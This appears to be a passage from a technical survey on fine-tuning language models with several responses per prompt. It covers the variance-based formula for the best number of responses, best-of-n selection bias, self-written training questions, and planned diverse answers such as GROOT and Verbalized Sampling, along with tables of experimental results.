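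So for a fixed number of prompt–response pairs, one response per prompt always gives the lowest variance. Keeping several can still make sense, because another response to an existing prompt costs less than a new prompt and its response. The saving is often large, since people may have to write, check or license new prompts, while a model can generate another response cheaply.

The variance matters because it limits how far the training loss can stray from the true average loss L. For a model with fixed parameters, Amin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

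$$|\hat L-L|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,(V_b+V_w/K)\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{2\,\ell_{\max}\log(2/\delta)}{3N}$$

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss. Training complicates this, because it chooses the parameters to fit the same data that the loss is measured on. A further bound in the paper holds for all parameter settings at once, and some of its terms also shrink only with the number of prompts.

When a model is fine-tuned on its own unaltered samples, the expected gradient is zero, so extra responses would only reduce random noise around zero. Reducing this variance is useful when a filter or the sampling settings have already changed the distribution of the samples.

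### The best number of answers

Let C_p be the cost of a prompt and C_r the cost of a response. A budget B pays for N = B/(C_p + K C_r) prompts. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat L)=\frac1B\Big(V_bC_p+V_wC_r+V_bC_r\,K+\frac{V_wC_p}{K}\Big)$$

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K because extra responses use up money for prompts, and the other shrinks because they average out noise. The derivative is zero when V_b C_r = V_w C_p/K², so

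$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{V_w}{V_b}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

For CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems with many solutions to each, Amin and colleagues measured V_w/V_b = 1.102. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, K* = √11.02 = 3.32. This is what a budget of 11,000 responses' worth of money would buy:

| Responses per prompt (K) | Prompts (N) | Variance relative to K = 1 |
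|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 917 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 846 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 786 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 611 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 423 | 1.20 |

The best whole number of responses per prompt is 3, and 16 is worse than 1. But 2 and 4 are nearly as good as 3, so a rough estimate of the variances is enough.

K has to be a whole number, which raises the bar for keeping a second response. Comparing K with K + 1 in the formula shows that one more response per prompt pays only if

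$$\frac{V_w}{V_b}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}>K(K+1)$$

Going from one response to two therefore requires this product to exceed 2, although K* is already above 1 whenever the product exceeds 1.

Amin and colleagues suggest estimating the variances by sampling 8 to 16 responses to each of 50 to 100 prompts and computing each response's loss under a reference model. The estimators are the same as for embeddings, including the correction for noise in the prompt means. However, two responses that use different methods can have the same loss if they are equally probable per token, so V_w can be small even when strategic diversity is high.

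Filtering also makes each kept response use more of the budget. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, each correct response takes ten samples on average, which divides K* by about 3.2. When thousands of problems are available for free, most of the budget goes to sampling, and the formula favours one response per prompt. The simple self-distillation of Zhang and colleagues, which uses one solution to each of about 10,000 problems, is close to that case.

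### How well the formula predicts gains

Amin and colleagues first ran a simulation in which they could calculate the variances. A small neural network learned to predict a number that could fall into one of three equally likely groups. Each prompt used four times as much of the budget as a response, and the budget covered anything from 80 prompts with one response each to 20 prompts with 16 each. The formula put the best number of responses per prompt, K*, at about 5.3, and the test loss was lowest at 6 to 8.

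The language-model experiments did not test this trade-off. They kept the prompts fixed and added responses, so a larger K meant more data in total. They measured the loss on held-out responses from the same data set.

Seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained on Gold, a set of instructions with 64 responses each, using K = 1 to 16 responses per instruction. Held-out loss fell with each increase in K for every model. Qwen-3.5-4B had the smallest total drop, from 1.363 to 1.292, and Gemma-4-E2B had the largest, from 1.604 to 1.444.

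They then compared K = 1 with K = 2 on four data sets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This was the more interesting test, because they had measured the variance ratio with the untrained model and could check whether it predicted the gain. The fourth column applies the whole-number condition to their ratios:

| Data set | V_w/V_b | K* if a prompt costs 10 responses | Best whole K | Loss at K = 1 | Loss at K = 2 | Reduction |
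|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 3.32 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 2.74 | 3 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

The two data sets with high ratios gained the most, as predicted, but UltraFeedback and Nectar are in the wrong order. A random ranking of four items would do at least this well one time in six.

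The data sets also had different numbers of prompts: 800 for CodeContests and Gold, 1,200 for Nectar and 1,600 for UltraFeedback. Moving from K = 1 to K = 2 removes V_w/(2N) from the variance, so the smaller sets should gain more anyway. (Dividing each ratio by the number of prompts does put all four in the right order, but it's easy to find such an adjustment after seeing four results.)

For UltraFeedback and Nectar, the optimal number of responses per prompt under the formula would be one at this cost ratio. A second response still reduced the loss, but the experiment didn't count the cost of adding it, so the result neither contradicts nor confirms the formula.

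The formula also predicts that each doubling of K should remove half as much variance as the one before, so the fourth drop in loss should be about an eighth of the first. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Gold, the successive drops were 0.041, 0.027, 0.026 and 0.021, so the fourth was about half of the first. Something besides variance in the loss estimate is probably contributing to the gains.

Repetition is one possible explanation. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the model with K = 1 was trained on each response 16 times as often as the model with K = 16. Repetition can lead a model to memorize particular responses, which raises held-out loss. Amin and colleagues call the design conservative because a small K gets more passes over its data, but the benefit of extra passes may depend on the measure. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026)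 reports that, with the number of updates fixed, training on fewer reasoning examples for more passes gave better benchmark scores.

The largest problem is that held-out loss is not task success. On CodeContests, where programs can be run against tests, the 10.1% fall in loss came with no gain in pass@1:

| Responses kept at random | Held-out loss | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.792 | 4.19% | 14% |
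| 2 | 0.712 | 4.13% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.699 | not reported | 13% |

The test had 100 problems, so the rise from 14% to 17% is three problems, and it disappeared at K = 4 even though the loss kept falling. (Gurung and colleagues also report a plateau in self-training.)

The trained model didn't write most of these responses either. For example, small open models such as Pythia wrote the ones in Gold. A model's own samples may have a quite different variance ratio, especially at a low temperature, so anyone planning self-training would have to measure the variances again instead of using the values in the table.

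### Which answers to keep

If a model generates many candidate answers for each prompt and we keep K of them at random, those K are still independent samples from the same distribution. Their average gradient has the same expected value for any K, and its variance falls as 1/K. Random selection therefore affects the noise in the gradient but not what the model learns to imitate.

Best-of-n selection keeps the candidates with the highest scores instead, which does change it. Suppose a model uses method A 70% of the time and method B 30% of the time, both correctly, and a reward model always scores B slightly higher. The best of n candidates uses method A only if all n do:

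| Candidates (n) | Share of the kept answers that use B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 16 | 99.7% |

Generating more candidates makes this bias worse. Amin and colleagues prove a more general version of the result, in which the favoured kind of response only needs to be more common among the very highest-scoring responses, whatever its average score. In their simulation, enlarging the pool from 8 candidates to 128 strengthened the bias.

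Selection can also reduce the noise without introducing the bias. With two equally common methods and K = 2, half of all random pairs use the same method twice. Choosing one response from each method keeps the proportions right and removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between methods. The true methods are unknown in practice, so Amin and colleagues approximate them with embeddings. Their selector, GRADES, adds one response at a time, choosing whichever best represents the candidates not yet covered, with more weight on high-scoring ones. Setting that extra weight to zero selects for diversity alone.

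With 16 of the 64 responses to each Gold prompt, the four approaches gave these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Selection | Held-out loss | Best reward among 16 outputs | Coverage of held-out responses | Diversity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.441 | 8.30 | 0.803 | 0.287 |
| Highest score | 1.483 | 11.15 | 0.796 | 0.240 |
| Diversity only | 1.446 | 8.43 | 0.805 | 0.333 |
| Score and diversity | 1.449 | 9.28 | 0.807 | 0.286 |

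Coverage is the cosine similarity between each held-out response and the closest of the model's outputs, and diversity is the mean cosine distance between the model's outputs. Training on the highest-scoring responses produced the highest reward but the least varied outputs. Training on randomly selected responses produced the best fit to the held-out responses, as the theory predicts, because both sets of responses come from the same distribution.

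Adding randomly chosen responses did not make the model's own outputs more varied. Diversity was 0.301 with one response per prompt and 0.287 with 16. Choosing responses for diversity did have an effect, but Amin and colleagues warn that embeddings of programs and proofs may miss differences in method.

Self-training is usually meant to shift the distribution, for example by filtering out wrong answers. On CodeContests, keeping the two highest-scoring solutions gave the best pass@16 (19%, two problems more than keeping two random ones). A reasonable approach to RFT is therefore to filter for correctness and then choose at random among the correct answers, which avoids favouring one correct method over another just because a reward model scores it higher.

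### When prompts repeat each other

The formula treats prompts as independent, but large collections contain many wordings of the same question, so a data set with one response per prompt can already contain several answers to the same question. For example, if 1,000 prompts consist of 250 questions worded four ways, one response per prompt is roughly equivalent to four responses to each of 250 prompts.

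To test this, Amin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a data set of 1,000 items, each with four wordings of a request and four different responses to each wording. They then trained on different parts of it:

| Training data for each item | Held-out loss | Drop from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one response | 1.691 | – |
| One wording, four different responses | 1.622 | 0.069 |
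| Four wordings, each with a different response | 1.616 | 0.075 |
| Four wordings, with near-duplicate responses | 1.630 | 0.061 |
| Four wordings, four responses to each | 1.566 | 0.125 |

Four wordings with different responses did about as well as four responses to a single wording. Amin and colleagues conclude that paraphrased prompts substitute for extra responses only when they come with distinct responses. But near-duplicate responses still produced 0.061 of the 0.075 gain, about four fifths. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than variety among the responses, such as the varied wording of the prompts or having four times as many examples.

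### Experiments that hold the total fixed

A direct test of this question has to hold the total number of responses fixed, so that more responses per prompt means fewer prompts. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) did this with mathematics problems, sampling 64,000 solutions from Qwen3-4B in each of six settings, which ranged from 500 problems with 128 solutions each to 16,000 problems with four each. It then fine-tuned on the correct solutions. The number of problems made very little difference to reasoning performance.

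This is surprising if the variance of the loss limits learning. With V_w and V_b about equal, the variance would be roughly 25 times higher for 500 problems than for 16,000. Apparently 500 problems were enough for the skill this kind of training teaches, and lowering the variance further made no difference. We can use the formula to find the allocation with the lowest variance, but not to determine whether variance limits learning.

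*OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) found that sampling several answers to each question from a teacher model was an effective way to enlarge a reasoning data set. This supports sampling more answers when questions are scarce, but it doesn't show that a fixed budget should go to more answers at the expense of prompts.

An older experiment does fix the budget, but it measures something else. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared ways to spend a fixed number of human ratings on chat responses. These are the reward-model scores for LLaMA-7B after SFT:

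| Prompts | Rated responses per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 54.63 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 55.53 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 56.13 |

More responses per prompt worked better than more prompts, including with the smaller OPT-1.3B. But for SFT, Song and colleagues trained only on the top-ranked response to each prompt, so a model with four rated responses per prompt learned from the best of four instead of the best of two. The result supports using the budget for selection, but it isn't evidence for or against keeping several answers per prompt.

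### Can a model write varied prompts itself?

If a model can write its own prompts, a prompt may cost little more than a response. The formula would then give one response per prompt as the best choice for all four data sets that Amin and colleagues compared. The savings are useful only if the prompts differ in substance, since near-copies add little beyond what extra answers to the same prompt would.

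Instruction-tuned models tend to repeat themselves at this task. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) gave two versions of Llama-3.1-70B the same three school mathematics problems and had each write 1,000 more. The mean pairwise cosine similarity was 0.421 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.313 for the base version, which has had only its initial training on text. The base model's problems were more varied even though it sampled at a lower temperature (0.7 compared with 1.0).

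The base model's problems were also worse. When GPT-4o had to pick out a generated problem placed among three real ones, it failed 51% of the time for the instruction-tuned model but 44% for the base model. (Random guessing would fail 75% of the time.) In BARE, the base model drafts each problem with its answer, and the instruction-tuned model then corrects and clarifies it without changing the theme. This preserved the variety, with a similarity of 0.305.

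The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark:

| Who drafted the problems | Who refined them | Mean similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 21.8% |
| Instruction-tuned 70B | nobody | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Base 70B | nobody | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned 70B | the same model | 0.422 | 25.4% |
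| Base 70B | instruction-tuned 70B | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned 70B | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base 70B | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

With the same refiner, switching to base-model drafts added 4.4 points in one case and 5.0 in the other. Each difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, if we ignore that the questions were the same, but both are gains. Refinement by GPT-4o mattered at least as much as the choice of drafts.

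The base model's advantage also depends on having very few examples. When Zhu and colleagues drew the three examples in each prompt from a larger set, the instruction-tuned model caught up once that set had around 100 examples. A varied set of examples can therefore replace the variety that the base model supplies.

Most of these experiments use a large model to teach a small one. The closest they come to self-training is when base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write the data and the instruction-tuned version trains on it:

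| Source of the data | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | LiveCodeBench test outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33% | 53% | 18.6% |
| Instruction-tuned 8B | 49% | 72% | 20.6% |
| Base 8B | 50% | 68% | 24.9% |
| BARE | 58% | 73% | 28.1% |

The first two benchmarks involve answering questions from retrieved documents, and the third involves predicting what a program should output. BARE did best on all three, although HotpotQA and PubMedQA had only 100 test questions each.

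However, greater measured diversity doesn't explain the gain on LiveCodeBench. There the BARE data had a higher mean similarity (0.462) than the instruction-tuned model's data (0.416), because the base model copied phrases from the examples. Conversely, asking GPT-4o to write mathematics problems as various invented people lowered the similarity to 0.308, about the same as for the base model, but the model trained on them reached only about 24%. Zhu and colleagues found that much of this variety was in the stories around the problems, not in the problems themselves.

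### Writing questions during training

A model can also write questions as it trains, so that they change along with its abilities. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model wrote a question as the "proposer", then answered it four times as the "solver". Reinforcement learning rewarded the solver for answers that matched the majority, and the proposer for questions on which some but not all of the four answers agreed. For programming, the proposer also wrote five tests, and the solver's reward was the fraction its code passed.

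| Task | Before | After self-questioning | Reward for format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Codeforces programming | 32.0% | 39.1% | – |

Each figure is the average, over three runs, of the best test score reached in 100 steps, which makes the figures slightly too high. The last column is a control in which the model earned its reward just for putting its answer in the right format. That alone accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, but for only a small part of the gain on multiplication.

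To test whether writing questions during training helps, Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 arithmetic questions in advance, 16 at a time, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. Training on these worked less well than training on questions written along the way. The advance questions were also less spread out in a plot of the questions' main directions of variation, but the paper gives no diversity score.

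The comparison changes more than one thing. The questions written during training came one at a time, from a different prompt, and the proposer's reward adjusted their difficulty. That reward seems to have mattered little on multiplication, because accuracy was 93.4% when the proposer was never updated. However, the two roles share the same parameters, so training the solver may still have changed the questions. Writing 16 questions at once may have contributed to the lower variety.

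*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, October 2026) goes further in using what the model writes. It gave Gemma 4 models only the names of topics, such as "college mathematics", and had them write questions with worked solutions. The first filter kept questions for which the model got the same answer again when it solved the question from scratch, and again after rewording it. The second kept those for which the model failed to give that answer in at least one of several ordinary attempts. The model would learn little from a question it always answers in the same way, for the same reason that a reward with no variance gives no gradient.

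The model being trained, the student, answers from the question alone. The teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's, also receives the worked solution. At each token of the student's answer, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The solution therefore serves as a hint, and the student doesn't have to copy it word for word as it would in ordinary SFT.

These are the average gains in points over the benchmarks that the topics covered, which were MMLU, GPQA and HellaSwag, plus GSM8K when the model was allowed to reason before answering:

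| Model | SFT on the same data | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same data | On-policy self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, answering directly | 1.7 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, reasoning first | 1.9 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, answering directly | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning first | 0.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

The largest gain was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, where the smaller model, answering directly, rose from 37.5% to 47.7%. Its scores had standard deviations of at most 1.2 points over three random seeds. All three methods used the same questions, so the differences between the columns come from the training method, not the variety of the questions.

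The generated questions were good enough to replace human ones. A similar method that used human-written questions, but no human answers, scored 1.0 to 2.8 points lower on average, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Filtering the questions helped a lot. The smaller model scored 42.7% on MMLU with neither filter and 45.4% with only the check for consistent answers.

More questions did not always help. Raising the number per round from 57 to 285 increased the MMLU score from 43.8% to 47.7%, but 570 per round gave 46.9%. The best score came after seven rounds, with about 2,000 questions in total, while 12 or 20 rounds gave 46.2%.

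Sick and colleagues chose the topics by hand, using the benchmarks' own subject categories where these existed, so some of the variety came from people rather than the model. Training on only the HellaSwag and GSM8K topics still raised the MMLU score by 5.1 points, so topic coverage doesn't fully explain the gains. The mix of topics also affected the MATH-500 score, which fell from 56.5% to 51.6% after training on the topics for MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K together, but rose to 64.1% when the HellaSwag topics were left out. The researchers did not measure how varied the questions were within each topic, so it is unknown whether more varied questions would have helped.

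## Does training on more varied answers produce a better model?

To test whether more varied answers produce a better model, researchers have to keep the prompts fixed and change how the model answers them. Keeping more randomly chosen responses isn't enough, because it leaves their distribution unchanged. Gurung and colleagues had a model plan several approaches to each problem before solving it. Training on the results roughly tripled the share of very hard programming problems that the model could solve in 64 attempts. However, planning changed more than the variety of the answers, and the experiments don't separate these changes.

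### Planning before answering

The training problems came from Cobalt, a collection of competitive programming problems. Gurung and colleagues sampled 64 independent solutions to each problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and kept the 1,833 problems that the model solved at most twice. They call these frontier problems.

The same model then listed four approaches to each problem, using one of two prompts. With Verbalized Sampling, it lists the approaches with an estimated probability for each. With GROOT, it writes a decision tree of the ways to solve the problem, then gives four different paths through the tree. For example, one problem is to count, for each query, how many trains from a list run entirely within a given stretch of railway. The main branches of the model's tree were checking every train for every query, using a data structure for two-dimensional ranges, sorting the trains and queries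 first, and using binary search.

Gurung and colleagues then put each approach into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction, which tells the model to solve the problem that way and to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. They discard any response that mentions the instruction, then fine-tune the model on the original problem, without the instruction, paired with each remaining response. STaR treated its hints the same way. The independent samples used for comparison come from the same prompt without an approach. At test time, every model receives only the problem.

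### Large gains with many attempts

With four responses per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833 training problems at least once, while independent sampling solved 42. After RFT on the correct responses, Gurung and colleagues tested the models on frontier problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. These are the averages of the two:

| Training data | Correct examples | pass@1 | pass@64 |
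|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent samples per problem | 44 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 64 independent samples | 749 | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| 64 independent samples at T = 1.5 | 1,080 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 GROOT samples | 220 | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 194 | 1.8% | 17.5% |

Both planning methods did much better than independent sampling, even when it had 16 times as many samples and about five times as many correct examples. A higher temperature helped independent sampling a little.

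Frontier problems are, by definition, ones that the original model is bad at. A model with merely different strengths would look better on them, and its losses on other problems wouldn't show. The full test sets of the same two benchmarks don't have this bias:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.8% | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| 64 independent samples at T = 1.5 | 21.9% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
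| 4 GROOT samples | 20.6% | 32.7% | 40.9% |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 20.9% | 33.2% | 42.0% |

The models trained on planned answers were about a point worse than the original with a single attempt, but 7 to 8 points better with 64. On LiveCodeBench problems of medium difficulty, Verbalized Sampling lowered pass@1 from 32.3% to 29.0% but raised pass@64 from 57.7% to 68.0%. On the hardest OJBench problems, every model scored about 2% even with 64 attempts. So this training produces a better model only for users who can make many attempts and check them.

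### Training only on wrong answers

The planned data contains more correct answers as well as more varied ones. To separate these, Gurung and colleagues also trained on only the incorrect responses, and on all responses without a filter. The table gives pass@64 on the held-out frontier problems:

| Source of the responses | Correct only | All | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 independent samples | 5.2% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
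| 64 independent samples at T = 1.5 | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 4 GROOT samples | 15.5% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.8% |

Training on wrong answers from the planning methods produced a better model than training on correct answers from independent sampling, so the benefit of planning can't come only from producing more correct training examples. Simple self-distillation had already shown that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked answers, but here all the correct answers were removed.

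The fairest comparison is within the last column, because the sets of incorrect responses from GROOT and from four independent samples are about the same size. Training on GROOT's set gives a score of 12.8%, compared with 5.5% for the independent samples. Comparing correct with incorrect responses is less fair, since four responses to each of 1,833 problems leave about 7,100 incorrect ones and only about 200 correct ones. Gurung and colleagues matched those sizes only in a separate experiment on stories.

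The table also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. For Verbalized Sampling, the set of all responses and the set of incorrect ones share about 97% of their examples, yet their scores differ by 2.3 points. Differences of about two points between other rows may therefore be noise.

The incorrect-only runs don't establish whether the variety of the approaches matters. Training on a model's own unaltered samples gives an expected gradient of zero, which is probably why unfiltered independent samples barely change the model. The planning methods avoid this because the prompt includes the approach during sampling but not during training. But using the same plan every time would also avoid the zero gradient. The model might simply learn to reason from a plan, or to consider why the obvious solution is too slow.

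A direct control would give the model a single approach to each problem and have it write four solutions using that approach. This would change only the variety of approaches, keeping the planning step, the hidden instruction and the number of responses the same. Gurung and colleagues did not run this control, so their results are stronger evidence that the whole procedure works than that it works because the approaches vary.

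### A larger teacher, and longer answers

Gurung and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, write the training data for the 4B model. Models trained on its answers wrote so much that they often hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, so the main comparison uses a limit of about 16,000. The table shows both limits, with the share of outputs cut off (measured on Cobalt training problems) next to pass@64 on the held-out frontier problems:

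| Training data (4 responses per problem) | Cut off at 8k | pass@64 at 8k | Cut off at 16k | pass@64 at 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from the 4B model itself | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Independent, from the 235B teacher | 18.2% | 12.4% | 7.1% | 13.4% |
| GROOT, from the 4B model itself | 28.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 20.1% |
| Verbalized Sampling, from the 4B model itself | 33.2% | 17.5% | 19.2% | 22.8% |
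| Verbalized Sampling, from the teacher | 41.9% | 11.8% | 30.6% | 17.7% |
| GROOT, from the teacher | 47.0% | 11.2% | 32.4% | 17.8% |

On the held-out benchmarks, the small model's own planned answers were better training data than independent answers from a teacher model almost 60 times its size. On Cobalt, the three results were about equal at the longer limit (39.3% for the teacher's independent answers, 39.5% for GROOT and 40.3% for Verbalized Sampling), but the teacher's answers were clearly better at the shorter limit.

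Using the teacher to write the planned answers made the planning methods worse, which Gurung and colleagues suggest may be due to a mismatch between the two models. In a second model family, it improved them. When a 120B teacher wrote the planned answers for Nemotron3-Nano-4B, pass@64 rose from 19.9% to 25.7% for GROOT and from 20.8% to 27.4% for Verbalized Sampling. As in the first family, self-generated planned answers still beat the teacher's independent answers, which gave 13.8%.

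The cut-off rates suggest another explanation for the gains. Planned data seems to teach the model to write for longer, and extra reasoning often helps on hard problems. In the first four rows, models that hit the limit more often score higher. Scores fall in the last two rows, but nearly a third of those outputs don't finish even at the longer limit. Doubling the limit added 4.6 and 5.3 points for the models trained on their own planned answers, but only 0.6 for the one trained on independent samples. With the longer limit, the planning methods also had a slightly higher pass@1 on the full test sets (22.1% and 22.6%) than training on four independent samples (21.5%).

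Variety could help by making answers longer, for instance if the model learns to compare several approaches before choosing one. But the planning prompts could also lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to variety. Comparing models trained on answers of similar length would help distinguish these explanations.

### Were the approaches really different?

Gurung and colleagues inferred diversity from its expected effects, such as higher pass@k. They did not count the distinct approaches in the training data or measure whether the trained models' answers were more varied. On the frontier problems, higher pass@k is weak evidence of more varied answers, because pass@1 also rose (from 0.2% to 1.8% for Verbalized Sampling), and that alone could raise pass@k. The full test sets give better evidence, because pass@64 rose while pass@1 fell slightly.

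The train problem shows why a direct count would be useful. One GROOT approach was to check every train for every query. The model wrote that this could take 20 billion operations and was too slow. Its program instead sorted the trains and queries and kept running totals, which is much closer to a different branch of the tree. The model also wrote that the binary search approach was invalid, but the program it produced from that description passed the tests. Verbalized Sampling's one correct program used a table of running totals, although its plan was to sweep along the railway.

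GROOT solved this problem in three of four attempts, Verbalized Sampling in one of four, and independent sampling in none of eight. The independently sampled solution that Gurung and colleagues print is the slow one. The plans may have helped by steering the model away from the obvious program, regardless of the approach each described. One example can't show how common this is, but it shows that four different plans don't guarantee four different solutions.

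Gurung and colleagues set separate temperatures for planning and solving, so they could vary the plans more without adding much randomness to the code. When they raised the planning temperature from 0.45 to 1.5 and the solving temperature from 0.85 to 1.0, pass@64 rose from 15.5% to 16.4% for GROOT but fell from 17.5% to 17.2% for Verbalized Sampling.

More samples didn't help either. Sampling eight planned responses per problem instead of four almost doubled the number of correct examples, but pass@64 was 14.7% for GROOT and 15.9% for Verbalized Sampling. An equal mix of the two methods, which often solve different problems, scored 16.6%. Gurung and colleagues suggest that the model may soon run out of distinct approaches it can execute. The plateau also fits the simpler explanation that a couple of hundred examples are enough to teach a habit of planning.

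### Planning stories

In a second task, the model plans about the next 200 words of a novel. A good plan should make the real passage easier to predict, so the score is the percentage by which the plan lowers the original model's perplexity on that passage. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.) There is no right or wrong answer, so Gurung and colleagues count a plan as successful if its score exceeds a threshold.

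They sampled 16 plans for each training passage and compared three ways of choosing from them: plans that lowered perplexity by at least 20%, the same number chosen at random, and the same number of the worst plans. The table gives the share of test passages for which at least one of 32 new plans lowered perplexity by 10% or more:

| Source of the plans | Best | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
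| Independent sampling | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| GROOT | 15.4% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 16.4% | 15.3% | 13.4% |

The original model scored 9.5%, so independent samples made almost no difference however they were chosen. Both planning methods kept most of their advantage with random selection, which again suggests that the advantage doesn't come from filtering for quality. But the worst GROOT plans gave only 1.4 points more than the worst independent samples, compared with a 6.3-point difference between the best of each. So quality matters more here than the programming results suggest, at least among the lowest-quality samples.

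### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs groups of responses with different rewards, so a model that sometimes solves hard problems should be a better starting point than one that never does. Gurung and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from each of their models. These are the pass@64 scores on held-out frontier problems, which differ between the two model families:

| Training data before reinforcement learning | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Nemotron, before | Nemotron, after |
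|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 30.3% |
| 4 independent samples | 5.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 GROOT samples | 15.5% | 18.0% | 19.9% | 31.0% |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 17.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 33.6% |

After reinforcement learning, the planning methods still had a clear lead with Qwen but not with Nemotron, although the Nemotron models trained on planned answers reached a given level sooner. With eight samples per problem, the lead with Nemotron was small even before reinforcement learning: 15.4% for GROOT and 17.1% for Verbalized Sampling, against 14.9% for independent sampling. The Nemotron comparisons are less certain than the Qwen ones because each Nemotron model had only one fine-tuning run.

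In story planning, reinforcement learning raised GROOT's score from 15.0% to 26.3% but lowered Verbalized Sampling's from 16.6% to 8.7%. Each method was trained only once, and these scores omit part of the reward, a penalty for plans that also fitted unrelated passages. With the penalty included, every model improved after training and GROOT still scored highest.

Varied answers should also help when a model combines several attempts into one. Gurung and colleagues tested this by starting with 16 solutions and having the model merge groups of four for ten rounds. On the full LiveCodeBench test set, merging raised accuracy from 34.2% to 39.9% for the original Qwen model and from 33.4% to 45.1% for the model trained with Verbalized Sampling. The best model trained on independent samples reached 42.5%. Results with Nemotron were mixed, and a model trained on eight independent samples per problem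 did best on two of the three benchmarks.

### Other evidence on varied answers

The idea that distinct answers matter most goes back to the 2023 work on RFT, in which Yuan and colleagues discarded solutions with repeated equations. When they kept the duplicates, accuracy was similar, though three of the four models did worse.

They also pooled solutions from four models, which raised the number of distinct solutions per problem from about five to about 13. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 41.7% with its own solutions to 49.3% with the pool. LLaMA-33B, which had gained nothing from its own solutions, improved from 54.6% to 57.9% with a pool from five models. These results suggest that variety helps, but the pools also contained more examples and included solutions from stronger models. The definition of "distinct" was also loose, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different equations.

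Verbalized Sampling was used earlier to generate training questions rather than answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions and Qwen3-32B answer them, then trained three smaller models on the results. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% before training, 30.6% after training on questions from an ordinary prompt, 34.3% when the prompt asked for several questions in sequence without probabilities, and 36.1% with the standard form of Verbalized Sampling.

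The useful part of the method is probably listing alternatives side by side, and asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers in one list. With up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, an 8B Llama model covered 96.5% of the valid answers with the plain request and 97.8% when the request also asked for probabilities. GPT-4o covered 94.1% with the plain request and 92.2% with probabilities. For the train problem, Qwen3-4B gave its four approaches probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

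A few experiments come closer to isolating variety, although most of them use answers from other models. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base separately on two sets of 300 mathematics solutions. One set had 300 problems with one solution each, and the other had 100 problems with three solutions each, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. They measured difference by using a language model to summarize the steps of each solution and an embedding model to compare the steps. Pass@1 was about the same for both sets, but the varied set raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points on three benchmarks.

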